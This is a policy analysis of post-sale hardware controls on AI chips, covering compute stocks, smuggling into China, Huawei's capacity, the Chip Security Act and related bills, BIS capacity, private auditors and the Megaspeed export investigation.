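The old chips still exist, despite these encouraging percentages. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Growth of 2.6 times a year would bring that to about 39 million by January 2027. If every chip sold after that date had a bound, the uncovered share would fall to 2% by January 2031, but the uncovered amount would still be 39 million H100-equivalents. A 90-day training run of 10^25 operations takes 3,250 H100s, so the uncovered chips would be enough for 12,000 such runs at once.

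Most of those chips belong to large cloud companies that have little reason to help a smuggler. The danger depends on how many are in the wrong hands. Epoch AI's median estimate is that enough chips have already been smuggled into China to build about 200 such clusters. Covering new chips would not affect the ones already smuggled.

### What a three-year delay does

A delay of *d* years multiplies the uncovered amount by *g*^*d*, because suppliers keep selling unbounded chips in the meantime. At *g* = 2.6, a three-year delay multiplies it by about 17.6. If coverage began in January 2030 instead of January 2027, the uncovered amount would be about 690 million H100-equivalents instead of 39 million. In January 2031, the uncovered share would be 38% instead of 2%.

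Shortages of electricity or factory capacity could slow this growth. If the stock only doubled each year from January 2027, a three-year delay would leave about 310 million H100-equivalents uncovered. Fast growth therefore helps a bound spread once it exists, but it also means that each year of delay leaves more chips uncovered. A three-year delay is realistic, since it falls within CNAS's estimate for the research alone.

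Old chips eventually go out of use. O'Gara and colleagues use a working assumption of about three years for the life of an AI chip. Most chips are new because the stock grows 2.6 times a year. If each lasted exactly three years, 90% of the uncovered computing power would remain one year after coverage began and 65% after two years. The rest would go out of use during the third year.

In practice, it would last longer. A cloud company may replace a three-year-old chip because a new one does more work for the same electricity, but the old chip often still works. Somebody who cannot lawfully buy a new chip has good reason to buy the old one second-hand and keep using it.

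O'Gara and colleagues therefore see particular value in methods that work on existing chips, even if those methods are less secure. A firmware licence or tracking software could cover some of these chips within months. It would mostly cover chips whose owners agreed to install it, so the uncovered chips would increasingly belong to people who had refused or whom nobody could find.

### Chips from outside the scheme

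The formula also assumes that every new chip has the bound. If 10% of new capacity lacked it, the uncovered share at *g* = 2.6 would be about 12% after four years and would level off near 10%. The uncovered amount would rise from 39 million to about 210 million H100-equivalents over those four years and keep growing.

Some uncovered chips could come from American suppliers. Nvidia's tracking requirement does not cover TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A US law could cover these chips if they were exported, but it could not require a Chinese company to build a limit into chips made and sold in China.

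Huawei is China's most important alternative supplier. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese report relaying the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, puts Huawei's expected shipments for 2026 at about 1.5 million AI chips, twice as many as in 2025, with about half from the new Ascend 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a similar production target for the main chip in that series and says output will probably fall short of demand. SMIC, which makes the chips, gets far fewer working ones from each silicon wafer than TSMC does with comparable technology.

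Counting chips overstates Huawei's position, since Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best. Epoch AI compares the two companies' output by their supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these figures would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach about 11%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that Huawei would still have less than half of Nvidia's output in 2027 if it increased production a hundredfold by then.

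However, Huawei's customers can train a powerful model without matching Nvidia's total output. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but it is 25 times what the 90-day training run needs.

Foreign supply may also grow. Chinese manufacturers plan to increase production of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has told investors that the shortage of manufacturing capacity should ease considerably in about five years. He has an interest in sounding confident, and other analysts expect China to take at least a decade to match today's best chipmaking equipment. If Liang is right, the shortage would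 ease in about 2031, before a slow rollout of secure chips was complete.

### Doing the same work with less compute

Better algorithms also let owners do more with chips that have no bound. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year, a run that takes 3,250 H100s today would take about 400 in three years. After four years, the 39 million uncovered H100-equivalents could do work that would take 620 million today, even if their owners added no chips.

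That rate is only an illustration, but prices for running models have fallen much faster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which would only halve the cost over that period. Most of the rest probably came from smaller models and better software, although companies may also have cut their profit margins. Gomes notes that training costs have not fallen as sharply and that the computing power for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated.

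An owner may not need to train a model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and compressed versions of some run on ordinary computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model's cyber capabilities matched those of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. A bound that kept someone from training a model with those capabilities might therefore delay them by only about half a year before they could download one. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training.

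Regulators could respond by applying bounds to less powerful chips and smaller training runs. But according to research Ansari cites, thresholds low enough to cover dangerous small models would disrupt many academic and business users. A small cluster that could train a dangerous model in 2030 might look much like one a university uses to study proteins.

The total amount of computing still matters for some uses. A person with one downloaded model can search one program for weaknesses, while a group with 10,000 chips can search thousands at once. Limits on large quantities of new chips could slow the group even if they didn't affect the person.

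### When covering new chips is enough

Supporters of hardware bounds can accept all these gaps and still argue that a bound is worth having if it covers most new capacity and makes evasion expensive. The argument works best for training the most advanced models, which takes huge numbers of recent chips. Old hardware uses more electricity for the same work, and a company that relies on it will find it increasingly hard to keep up. Manufacturers can also fix a weakness in the next generation of chips, so attackers have to start again, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

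The cost of evasion per chip depends on whether an attacker can repeat it cheaply. Suppose somebody spends $20 million to find a way round a bound. At $2 an hour, a chip earns about $17,500 a year. With 1,000 chips, the attack costs $20,000 per chip, more than a year's earnings. If the same method works on 100,000 chips at no extra cost, it costs $200 per chip, or about four days' earnings. But if every chip needs its own $20,000 of laboratory work, having more chips doesn't lower the cost per chip.

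Petrie's design with thousands of off-switches is meant to make attackers do costly work on each chip. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did not require such work, because independent developers could share software that restored full speed.

The argument fails if the owner can do enough harm with chips that are already outside the scheme. A group that wants to run a downloaded model on 500 old H100s can do so however secure the 2030 generation is. The argument also fails if the aim is to slow a country that can make enough of its own chips, even if those chips are worse and cost more.

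Nor does making evasion detectable restrain a government that has openly left an agreement and is willing to go without new chips.

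## Arguments for and against relying on control after sale

A limit on how chips can be used after sale could be worth having even if it does not cover older chips and fails on some new ones, provided sale controls stay as strict as they are. The limit would be much riskier if a government used it to justify selling to buyers it now refuses. People arguing about chip controls often do not distinguish between adding such limits to existing sale controls and loosening sale controls because of them. For example, a location check that detected half of all diverted chips would be a clear gain if nothing else changed, but it would be a poor reason to start selling to a likely smuggler.

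### Adding bounds or relaxing sale controls

Most supporters of the Chip Security Act want new limits on top of the existing controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs the Act along with two bills that would tighten sale controls. Eastland quotes her summary of all three bills: don't send chips to China, don't send the equipment to make them, and tag "any chip that leaves the United States". Dorsey likewise writes in a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation that the Act "doesn't diminish the need for robust advanced semiconductor export controls".

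Hardly anyone argues outright that control after sale could replace sale controls, but some proposals would loosen sale controls slightly in return for some control after sale. BIS suggested in October 2023 that it might exempt chips with suitable built-in limits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) calls the Act essential to "enabling the aggressive diffusion of America's AI technology stack worldwide" without helping adversaries. CSIS doubts that compulsory tracking would work and says hardware mandates "cannot replace intelligence-driven enforcement", but it proposes easier access to American technology for foreign companies that volunteer for checks on how they use it.

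These proposals make most sense for buyers in friendly or neutral countries, where the worry is that the chips will end up with somebody else. They don't apply easily to Chinese AI companies, because if BIS licensed a sale to a company in Beijing, a location check would show the chips where they were supposed to be. Only a limit on what the chips can be used for would help, and reliable ways to check such a limit are still years off.

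### What a bound can do that an export licence cannot

Officials decide whether to grant an export licence based on what they know about the buyer before the chips ship. In Hendrix's transcript of the Senate hearing, Tim Scott cites reports of chips being diverted to Chinese-owned companies and of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Southeast Asia. Refusing direct sales to China doesn't prevent either practice. A location check can reveal that chips have been diverted, and customer screening under the new remote-access rule can reveal Chinese developers renting access.

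Control after sale also lets a government change the limits on chips that buyers already have. When BIS extended its controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 in October 2023, it stopped further sales, but Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought. If those chips had needed a new operating licence every 30 days, BIS could have stopped them from working within a couple of months, though it might have decided not to because the buyers had broken no rule.

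The same flexibility could benefit buyers. If a country improved its own export controls, a regulator could give data centres there longer licences or let them connect more chips, without replacing any hardware. Laws can be much slower to adjust. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, recalls in Townhall that Congress tightened export rules for commercial satellites in 1998 and took nearly 15 years to reform them. The administration could not relax the rules itself in the meantime, because Congress had written them into law. A limit on chips that Congress set out in similar detail would have the same problem.

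Controls that work after sale could also allow sales that a cautious official would otherwise refuse. Suppose a new company in Malaysia wants 200 chips to run software for hospitals. It has no record for BIS to examine, and it looks like a shell company set up to smuggle chips. If the chips had to confirm their location every week, BIS could approve the order and learn quickly if they had been moved.

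### Selling 10,000 chips

A simple calculation shows how much a bound could help. The number of chips that end up in unauthorised use is:

unauthorised chips = chips sold × chance of diversion × (1 − chance that the bound stops a diverted chip)

Suppose a supplier sells 10,000 chips to buyers in third countries, each chip has a 10% chance of diversion, and a post-sale control stops 80% of diverted chips from being used. On average, smugglers would divert 1,000 chips and the control would stop 800, leaving 200 in unauthorised use.

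Both percentages are illustrative. The accounts of Huang's Senate testimony, including Mollman's, don't give a rate of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China comes to about 4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026. The world total includes the large American cloud companies, so the rate among risky buyers is probably higher. Nobody has measured how many diverted chips a bound would stop.

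If the government keeps its sale controls as they are, adding the bound cuts unauthorised use from 1,000 chips to 200. Even a bound that stopped only half of the unauthorised use would be an improvement, provided it didn't cost too much or create new dangers.

If the government relaxes its sale controls because of the bound, the extra sales can cancel the gain. With no bound, 10,000 sales are expected to lead to 1,000 chips in unauthorised use. The last column of the table shows how many chips a supplier could sell before reaching that number.

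| Share of diverted chips that the bound stops | Unauthorised chips from 10,000 sales | Sales that would leave 1,000 unauthorised chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 20,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 50,000 |
| 95% | 50 | 200,000 |

Buyers that a government now refuses are also likely to be riskier than those it accepts. If the chance of diversion among them were 40%, selling them 10,000 chips with the same bound would leave 800 in unauthorised use.

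### What a refused buyer gets instead

Refusing the 10,000 sales would keep all of these chips out of unauthorised use. But the people who wanted to divert them might instead buy Huawei chips, rent computing power from a data centre abroad or smuggle chips from another supplier.

The next table compares refusing a sale with selling under the 80% bound. It gives the computing power that reaches unauthorised users, counted in original chips. The middle row roughly matches the case where diverters get one of Huawei's best chips, which has about a quarter of the power of Nvidia's best, in place of each chip they wanted.

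| What the diverters can get instead | Refuse the sale | Sell, and diverters don't replace stopped chips | Sell, and diverters replace stopped chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Chips a quarter as powerful | 250 | 200 | 400 |
| Equally powerful chips | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

In the last column, the diverters keep the 200 chips that still work and find substitutes for the other 800. With substitutes a quarter as powerful, they have 200 + 800 × 0.25 = 400 units, compared with 250 if the government had refused to sell. Selling is never better than refusing in that column.

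Selling can be better than refusing to sell if the diverters can't replace the chips that stop working, perhaps because they have already spent their money on them. The poorer the substitutes, the larger the share of diverted chips the bound has to stop. If there are no substitutes, even a bound that stops 95% of diverted chips leaves 50 more working than refusal does. If the substitutes are a quarter as powerful, the bound has to stop more than 75% for selling to be better.

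These figures leave out the 9,000 chips that smugglers don't divert. If a government refuses the sale, Malaysian hospitals and universities lose access to those chips, and Nvidia loses the income. It might reasonably accept a few hundred units of extra unauthorised computing power to avoid that. It would be much less willing if the likely diverter were a weapons laboratory.

### A delivered chip cannot be recalled

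An average of 80% can hide a risk of total failure. The bound might reliably stop four out of five diverted chips, or it might have an 80% chance of stopping all of them and a 20% chance of stopping none, because one flaw would let every smuggler get round it.

The expected number of unauthorised chips is 200 either way, but the consequences differ. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of full speed, 200 of them would need about four years to train a model with 10^25 operations. A flaw that released all 1,000 would cut that time to less than ten months.

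A government that refuses a sale can approve it later, but one that approves a sale can't get the chips back if it then finds that the bound doesn't work. This is a good reason to test a bound for several years before relaxing any sale control because of it. It doesn't justify leaving the bound off chips that the government was going to let out anyway, since those would be just as hard to recall without it.

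Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows how little a supplier can do about chips it has already sold. According to The Korea Times, Huang testified that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. This prevented further sales but did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

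An operating licence partly answers the objection, because a chip that needs renewals can stop working without anyone collecting it. This works only if the smuggler hasn't defeated the licence check, and the objection is about that kind of failure.

### A new security weakness

A mandated control adds something to a chip that an attacker could exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, says that American and allied governments, companies and power networks would use the same chips. An attacker who found a flaw in the location check might learn where sensitive computers are. If the control could also disable a chip, an attacker might use it to shut down a hospital or other vital service. The Center adds that old chips could keep such a flaw long after it was fixed in newer ones.

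Nvidia makes the same argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that contains its GPUs. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes the company's warning that backdoors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

The security risk depends greatly on the type of control. Sending an inspector adds no code to the chip. A timed location check adds software that answers outside messages, but that software doesn't need the power to turn anything off. An operating licence is riskier because it is designed to stop the chip when the licence expires. An attacker could stop every chip that depends on these licences without breaking into the chips, by blocking the regulator's servers until the licences expired.

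Much of the equipment on Nvidia's list also falls outside the Chip Security Act, which covers chips for data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation says opponents wrongly describe the Act as a demand for kill switches. The Act does not require them, although its June 2026 wording would not prevent the Commerce Secretary from asking for them under other powers.

Chips carry this kind of risk even without a mandated control. Nvidia already signs the firmware that its GPUs run, so someone who stole the signing key could do great damage. A fair comparison would measure how much danger a new control adds.

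Opponents often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government decode them. Each communication carried a special field that officials could use to recover the key. In 1994, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to get around this. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so a user could try random values until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then encrypt messages that the government couldn't read. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the government's back door, but Blaze's finding was closer to the opposite.

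Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners can escape a mandated control than that outsiders can take one over. It also failed commercially, and according to the Center, only one commercial phone included it.

### Whether customers will go elsewhere

Foreign customers might avoid American chips that the US government could monitor or switch off. The clearest sign of this concern came on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

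China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, and the company denied that anyone could access or control its chips remotely. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that the summons came about two weeks after the United States had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not typically treat a summons as a penalty. Less than a week after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a company statement rejecting back doors and kill switches. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes him as a former US government cybersecurity official.

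No law required tracking at the time, so the proposals alone were enough to cause Nvidia trouble. But the Chinese government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. CSIS says the government had used earlier US export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. So the government's complaint is weak evidence of how a private buyer in Malaysia or Germany would behave.

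On 30 November 2026, sixteen months after the summons, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tracking software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the software reads data from the servers without changing anything, and that customers can examine its code. The requirement doesn't quite contradict Reber, who had rejected controls that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent.

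Nvidia probably wouldn't have introduced the requirement if it expected many of the affected customers to leave, though it was also under heavy pressure from Congress. The effect on sales isn't known. On 4 December the requirement was four days old, and Nvidia had not given a date for enforcing it or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed any penalties.

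Customers who dislike surveillance have some reason to object to Fleet Intelligence in particular. Dorsey points out that a timed check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other information, but Fleet Intelligence also collects figures such as power use, which could help Nvidia work out when a customer is training a model. A government that wanted only to detect smuggling could require the timed check and leave the rest optional.

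CSIS cites an example from the arms trade, where Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or cancelled plans to buy the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they feared that the United States could control it through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so it is hard to say how many sales were lost because of the software.

### The satellite precedent

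Tiahrt, who voted for the 1998 satellite export rules, believes that Congress is about to make the same mistake with chips. After hearing that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress placed commercial communications satellites under ITAR, the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free". Tiahrt says that by the time Congress reformed the rules, the Defense and State Departments had concluded that the rules were harming American industry and national security.

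His article is an opinion piece and gives no figure for the sales American companies lost. Demand for communications satellites also fell after the telecoms boom ended in about 2000, which would have hurt American manufacturers under any export rules. The "ITAR-free" label is good evidence that some customers wanted to avoid American controls, but it doesn't show how much of the industry's decline the rules caused.

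The satellite rules also mainly restricted the sale of American satellites and parts, and did not put tracking devices in them. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence against refusing sales than against allowing them with controls that apply afterwards. Customers who can't get a licence have to look elsewhere, whereas someone who dislikes a location check can still decide that an Nvidia chip is worth buying.

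The same is true of Tiahrt's evidence about Huawei. He reports that it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. For most of that time, the United States was blocking or restricting sales of Nvidia's better chips there, and there was no compulsory tracking to drive buyers away. Huawei's growth is much easier to explain by those restrictions and China's support for its own chipmakers.

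Outside China, buyers had few good alternatives to Nvidia in 2026. Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia in many countries. Losing customers to rival chipmakers is more likely to become a serious problem in the 2030s, especially if buyers have spent years worrying that the US government could turn off their chips.

### Abuse of the power to switch off

A government could use control over chips after sale for purposes unrelated to smuggling or dangerous AI. The United States can already refuse to sell new chips to Malaysia during a trade dispute. If Malaysian data centres depended on American operating licences, the United States could also threaten to shut down the chips they already had. That threat would be much more powerful, because hospitals and banks would be relying on those chips.

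Some people object to any single authority having the power to stop most of the world's AI computing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that one can argue it is undesirable for anyone to have absolute control over AI development. He thinks governance should aim for "a modicum of order" instead. He is discussing AI companies rather than chips, but the argument applies well to such an authority.

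Control after sale doesn't have to concentrate power that much. A system that only reports a chip's location to the government gives it no way to stop the chip. For stronger controls, the law could require a court's approval before anyone withheld a licence, or several governments could each hold part of the authority. These safeguards would make abuse harder but would also slow the response to a real emergency.

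Officials can also abuse their discretion by being too lenient. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever happened in that case, reliable location reports from a chip do little good if officials don't want to act on them.

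### Policy in 2026

American policy in 2026 moved inconsistently from controlling sales to controlling use. The clearest step came in January, when BIS began to consider H200 sales to China case by case, with conditions on remote users. By 11 May, Lau and colleagues report, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. Suppliers had not delivered any of them by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

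By November, the government was tightening both kinds of control. The remote-access rule also made licences compulsory for chips going to five countries. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. The bills before Congress at the start of December had the same mixture:

| Bill | Main type of control | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
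| AI Overwatch Act | Sale control | Block sales of the most advanced chips to China; give Congress a larger role in reviewing export rules; restrict Chinese companies' remote access |
| Match Act | Sale control | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including equipment from allied countries |
| Chip Security Act | Use bound | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips |
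| Remote Access Security Act | Legal authority for a use bound | Let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of chips abroad |

Congressional leaders had cleared the first three for the annual defence bill. Eastland says the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would ban them permanently. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, so a ban at that level would not by itself stop H200 sales.

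The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with key allies first, then apply US controls to foreign equipment makers, mainly ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned some maintenance of machines already in China, but the later one would require the companies to get US permission for it. Restricting maintenance is a control after sale, because a machine eventually stops working if nobody may repair it.

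Nvidia also became less hostile to sale controls. In 2025 it led a successful lobbying campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. By the end of November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, the company had signalled that it was open to supporting limits on exports to US adversaries.

Controls on chipmaking equipment can make use bounds more effective, because smugglers whose Nvidia chips stop working will have a harder time replacing them if Chinese factories can't supply good substitutes. In the earlier example, if each substitute had a tenth of the power of an Nvidia chip instead of a quarter, the diverters' total would fall from 400 units to 280. Their total if the sale were refused would also fall, from 250 units to 100, so refusing the sale would still leave them with less.

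## What regulators and chip suppliers would have to take on

BIS decides on an export licence once, before the chips ship, but somebody has to maintain a limit on how a chip can be used for as long as the chip works. If a chip lasts three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, and needs a new operating licence every 30 days, somebody has to issue about 36 of them.

The continuing work consists of five duties:

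| Duty | What it involves | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Deciding where a chip may run, how long a licence lasts or how much computing needs approval | A legislature, BIS or a group of governments |
| Issuing and renewing permissions | Checking that each chip still qualifies and signing its next licence | A regulator, a supplier or several parties together |
| Investigating alarms | Finding out why a chip missed a check, if necessary by visiting the site | BIS, the supplier, private auditors or local police |
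| Hearing appeals | Deciding whether a restriction was a mistake and who pays for it | A court or another body that did not order the restriction |
| Updating firmware | Correcting security flaws in chips already in use | The supplier, perhaps with other parties' approval |

A system that only checked location would have no operating licences to renew, but it would still need people for the other four duties.

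Limits on computing have to be revised as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to update the limits. The panel could lower a limit when a new model matched an older one's performance using less computing. The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's computing threshold without a full vote in Parliament, but if Congress set a threshold in a statute, only Congress could change it.

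Suppliers may lose interest in updating firmware once a chip is old, because they earn their money from new ones. A smuggler could then keep exploiting a known flaw. The flexHEG design avoids this by stopping chips that miss an update, but a supplier that released an update late could stop its honest customers' chips too. Petrie and colleagues would let whoever sets the rules lengthen or shorten the time between updates.

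### BIS's staff and budget

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the act would require only 10 more full-time employees. They would cost an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. The estimate is for the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026.

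CBO expects these employees to finish the regulations, process licence applications, find exporters operating without a licence and report to Congress. CBO does not mention inspecting data centres or running landmark servers. The low estimate makes sense if suppliers do most of the checking, which the Act allows.

BIS would add this work to its existing checks. Avellar says BIS was already having significant difficulty with those checks in July 2026, largely because of its relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar says this would still not close the gap. Ten employees at CBO's average cost would total $2.4 million a year, about 0.5% of that request.

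The number of chips they would have to watch is uncertain, because neither exporters nor officials have had a reliable way to track them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covered more than 100,000 GPUs in November 2026, or 10,000 for each new employee. The total abroad is certainly much higher. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, or 66,000 for each employee.

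Software can do the routine checks, but people have to deal with the failures. If a million chips were each checked monthly and one check in 1,000 failed for an innocent reason, there would be 12,000 false alarms a year. Ten people working 220 days a year could spend about an hour and a half on each, if they did nothing else. There might be far fewer separate cases, because one broken cable can cause every chip at a site to miss its check, but a serious case can take years.

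The $12 million also leaves out most of what suppliers would spend. CBO does not count meeting licence conditions as a new mandate, because exporters already need a licence and cannot presume they will get one. Other companies that make, sell or transfer the chips would have to give the Commerce Department information on request, which CBO does count as a mandate. It expects complying to cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law classes a private-sector mandate as expensive.

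### Accredited private auditors

Avellar says that BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could carry out each of the checks in the IAPS guide. The accreditation system does not exist yet, but another IAPS report, by Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, describes the proposal in detail.

The main advantage of using auditing firms is that the number of auditors could grow with the number of chips without a matching increase in government staff. An auditing firm in Malaysia could visit a data centre in Johor at short notice, and its staff would be more likely to know local companies and read local records. BIS could concentrate on approving the firms, checking their work and following up the cases they reported.

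Auditors could also check customers before a sale. Avellar describes software that searches company filings for hidden owners and links to restricted organisations. The seller can then compare the buyer's stated purpose with its actual business. If a company says it needs 200 chips for hospital software but its records show that it imports furniture, the seller should ask for an explanation. Avellar notes that the ownership search is useful before export but cannot serve as continuing monitoring.

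Private auditors would have a conflict of interest if data centres chose and paid them, because an auditor that reported problems might lose the customer to one that did not. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and sending its own inspectors to repeat some audits. If BIS repeated a random 5% of audits, an auditor that falsified 20 reports would have about a 64% chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.95^20). For 1,000 audits a year, BIS would need to repeat only 50.

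An auditor would also need the right to enter the building and open boxes. The sale contract could grant that right, and the supplier could refuse further sales to a customer that blocked a visit. But a private firm could not force its way in, so a customer that wanted no more chips could turn it away.

### When sellers monitor their own customers

The supplier is well placed to watch its chips because it knows their serial numbers, can verify their signatures and already sends engineers to customers' sites. But it loses money when it finds a problem. 聯合新聞網, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips, which is more than four times the budget the administration requested for BIS.

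A supplier may also prefer not to inspect closely, because its liability under US export rules often depends on what it knew, and an inspection that finds something suspicious can make the next sale illegal. The presumption of knowledge in the November 2026 rule reduces this incentive, but BIS still has to notice that the supplier's records are incomplete.

KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), an NPR report, says that Nvidia provides extensive financing to other technology companies. If Nvidia had invested in a customer, cutting off that customer's chips would cost Nvidia part of its investment as well as future sales.

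### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It is based in Singapore and supplied chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Renting those chips to Chinese companies would not necessarily have broken the rules at the time.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments published an unusual joint statement about their investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the official timeline:

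- 2024: Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- May 2025: investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the same month.
- Afterwards: the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

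The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The most suggestive evidence is in *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times about a Shanghai data centre with ties to Huang and Megaspeed. A company there had offered a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as security for a loan, and the loan documents listed the rack's serial number. Bloomberg traced the number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which would not say who had bought the rack. This is good evidence that restricted chips reached the site, but it does not show who sent them.

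According to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*, Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

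It is also unclear whether Nvidia's ban stopped the purchases. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from a conservative news site, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban. He also asked whether the ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The government's statement did not address either point.

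### What each side knew

Nvidia says it acted voluntarily. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that the company says it had never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. BIS uses these letters to formally notify a supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia may still have had informal warnings. According to 聯合新聞網, American officials visited Speedmatrix's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, found some chips still in their boxes and suspected diversion, but had no firm proof. They had passed their concerns to Nvidia by October 2025.

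Huang says he learned of the investigation sometime in 2024 and first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Senator Tim Scott has told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, and has asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. The list would show whether BIS sent a formal warning, but not what officials told Nvidia in conversation.

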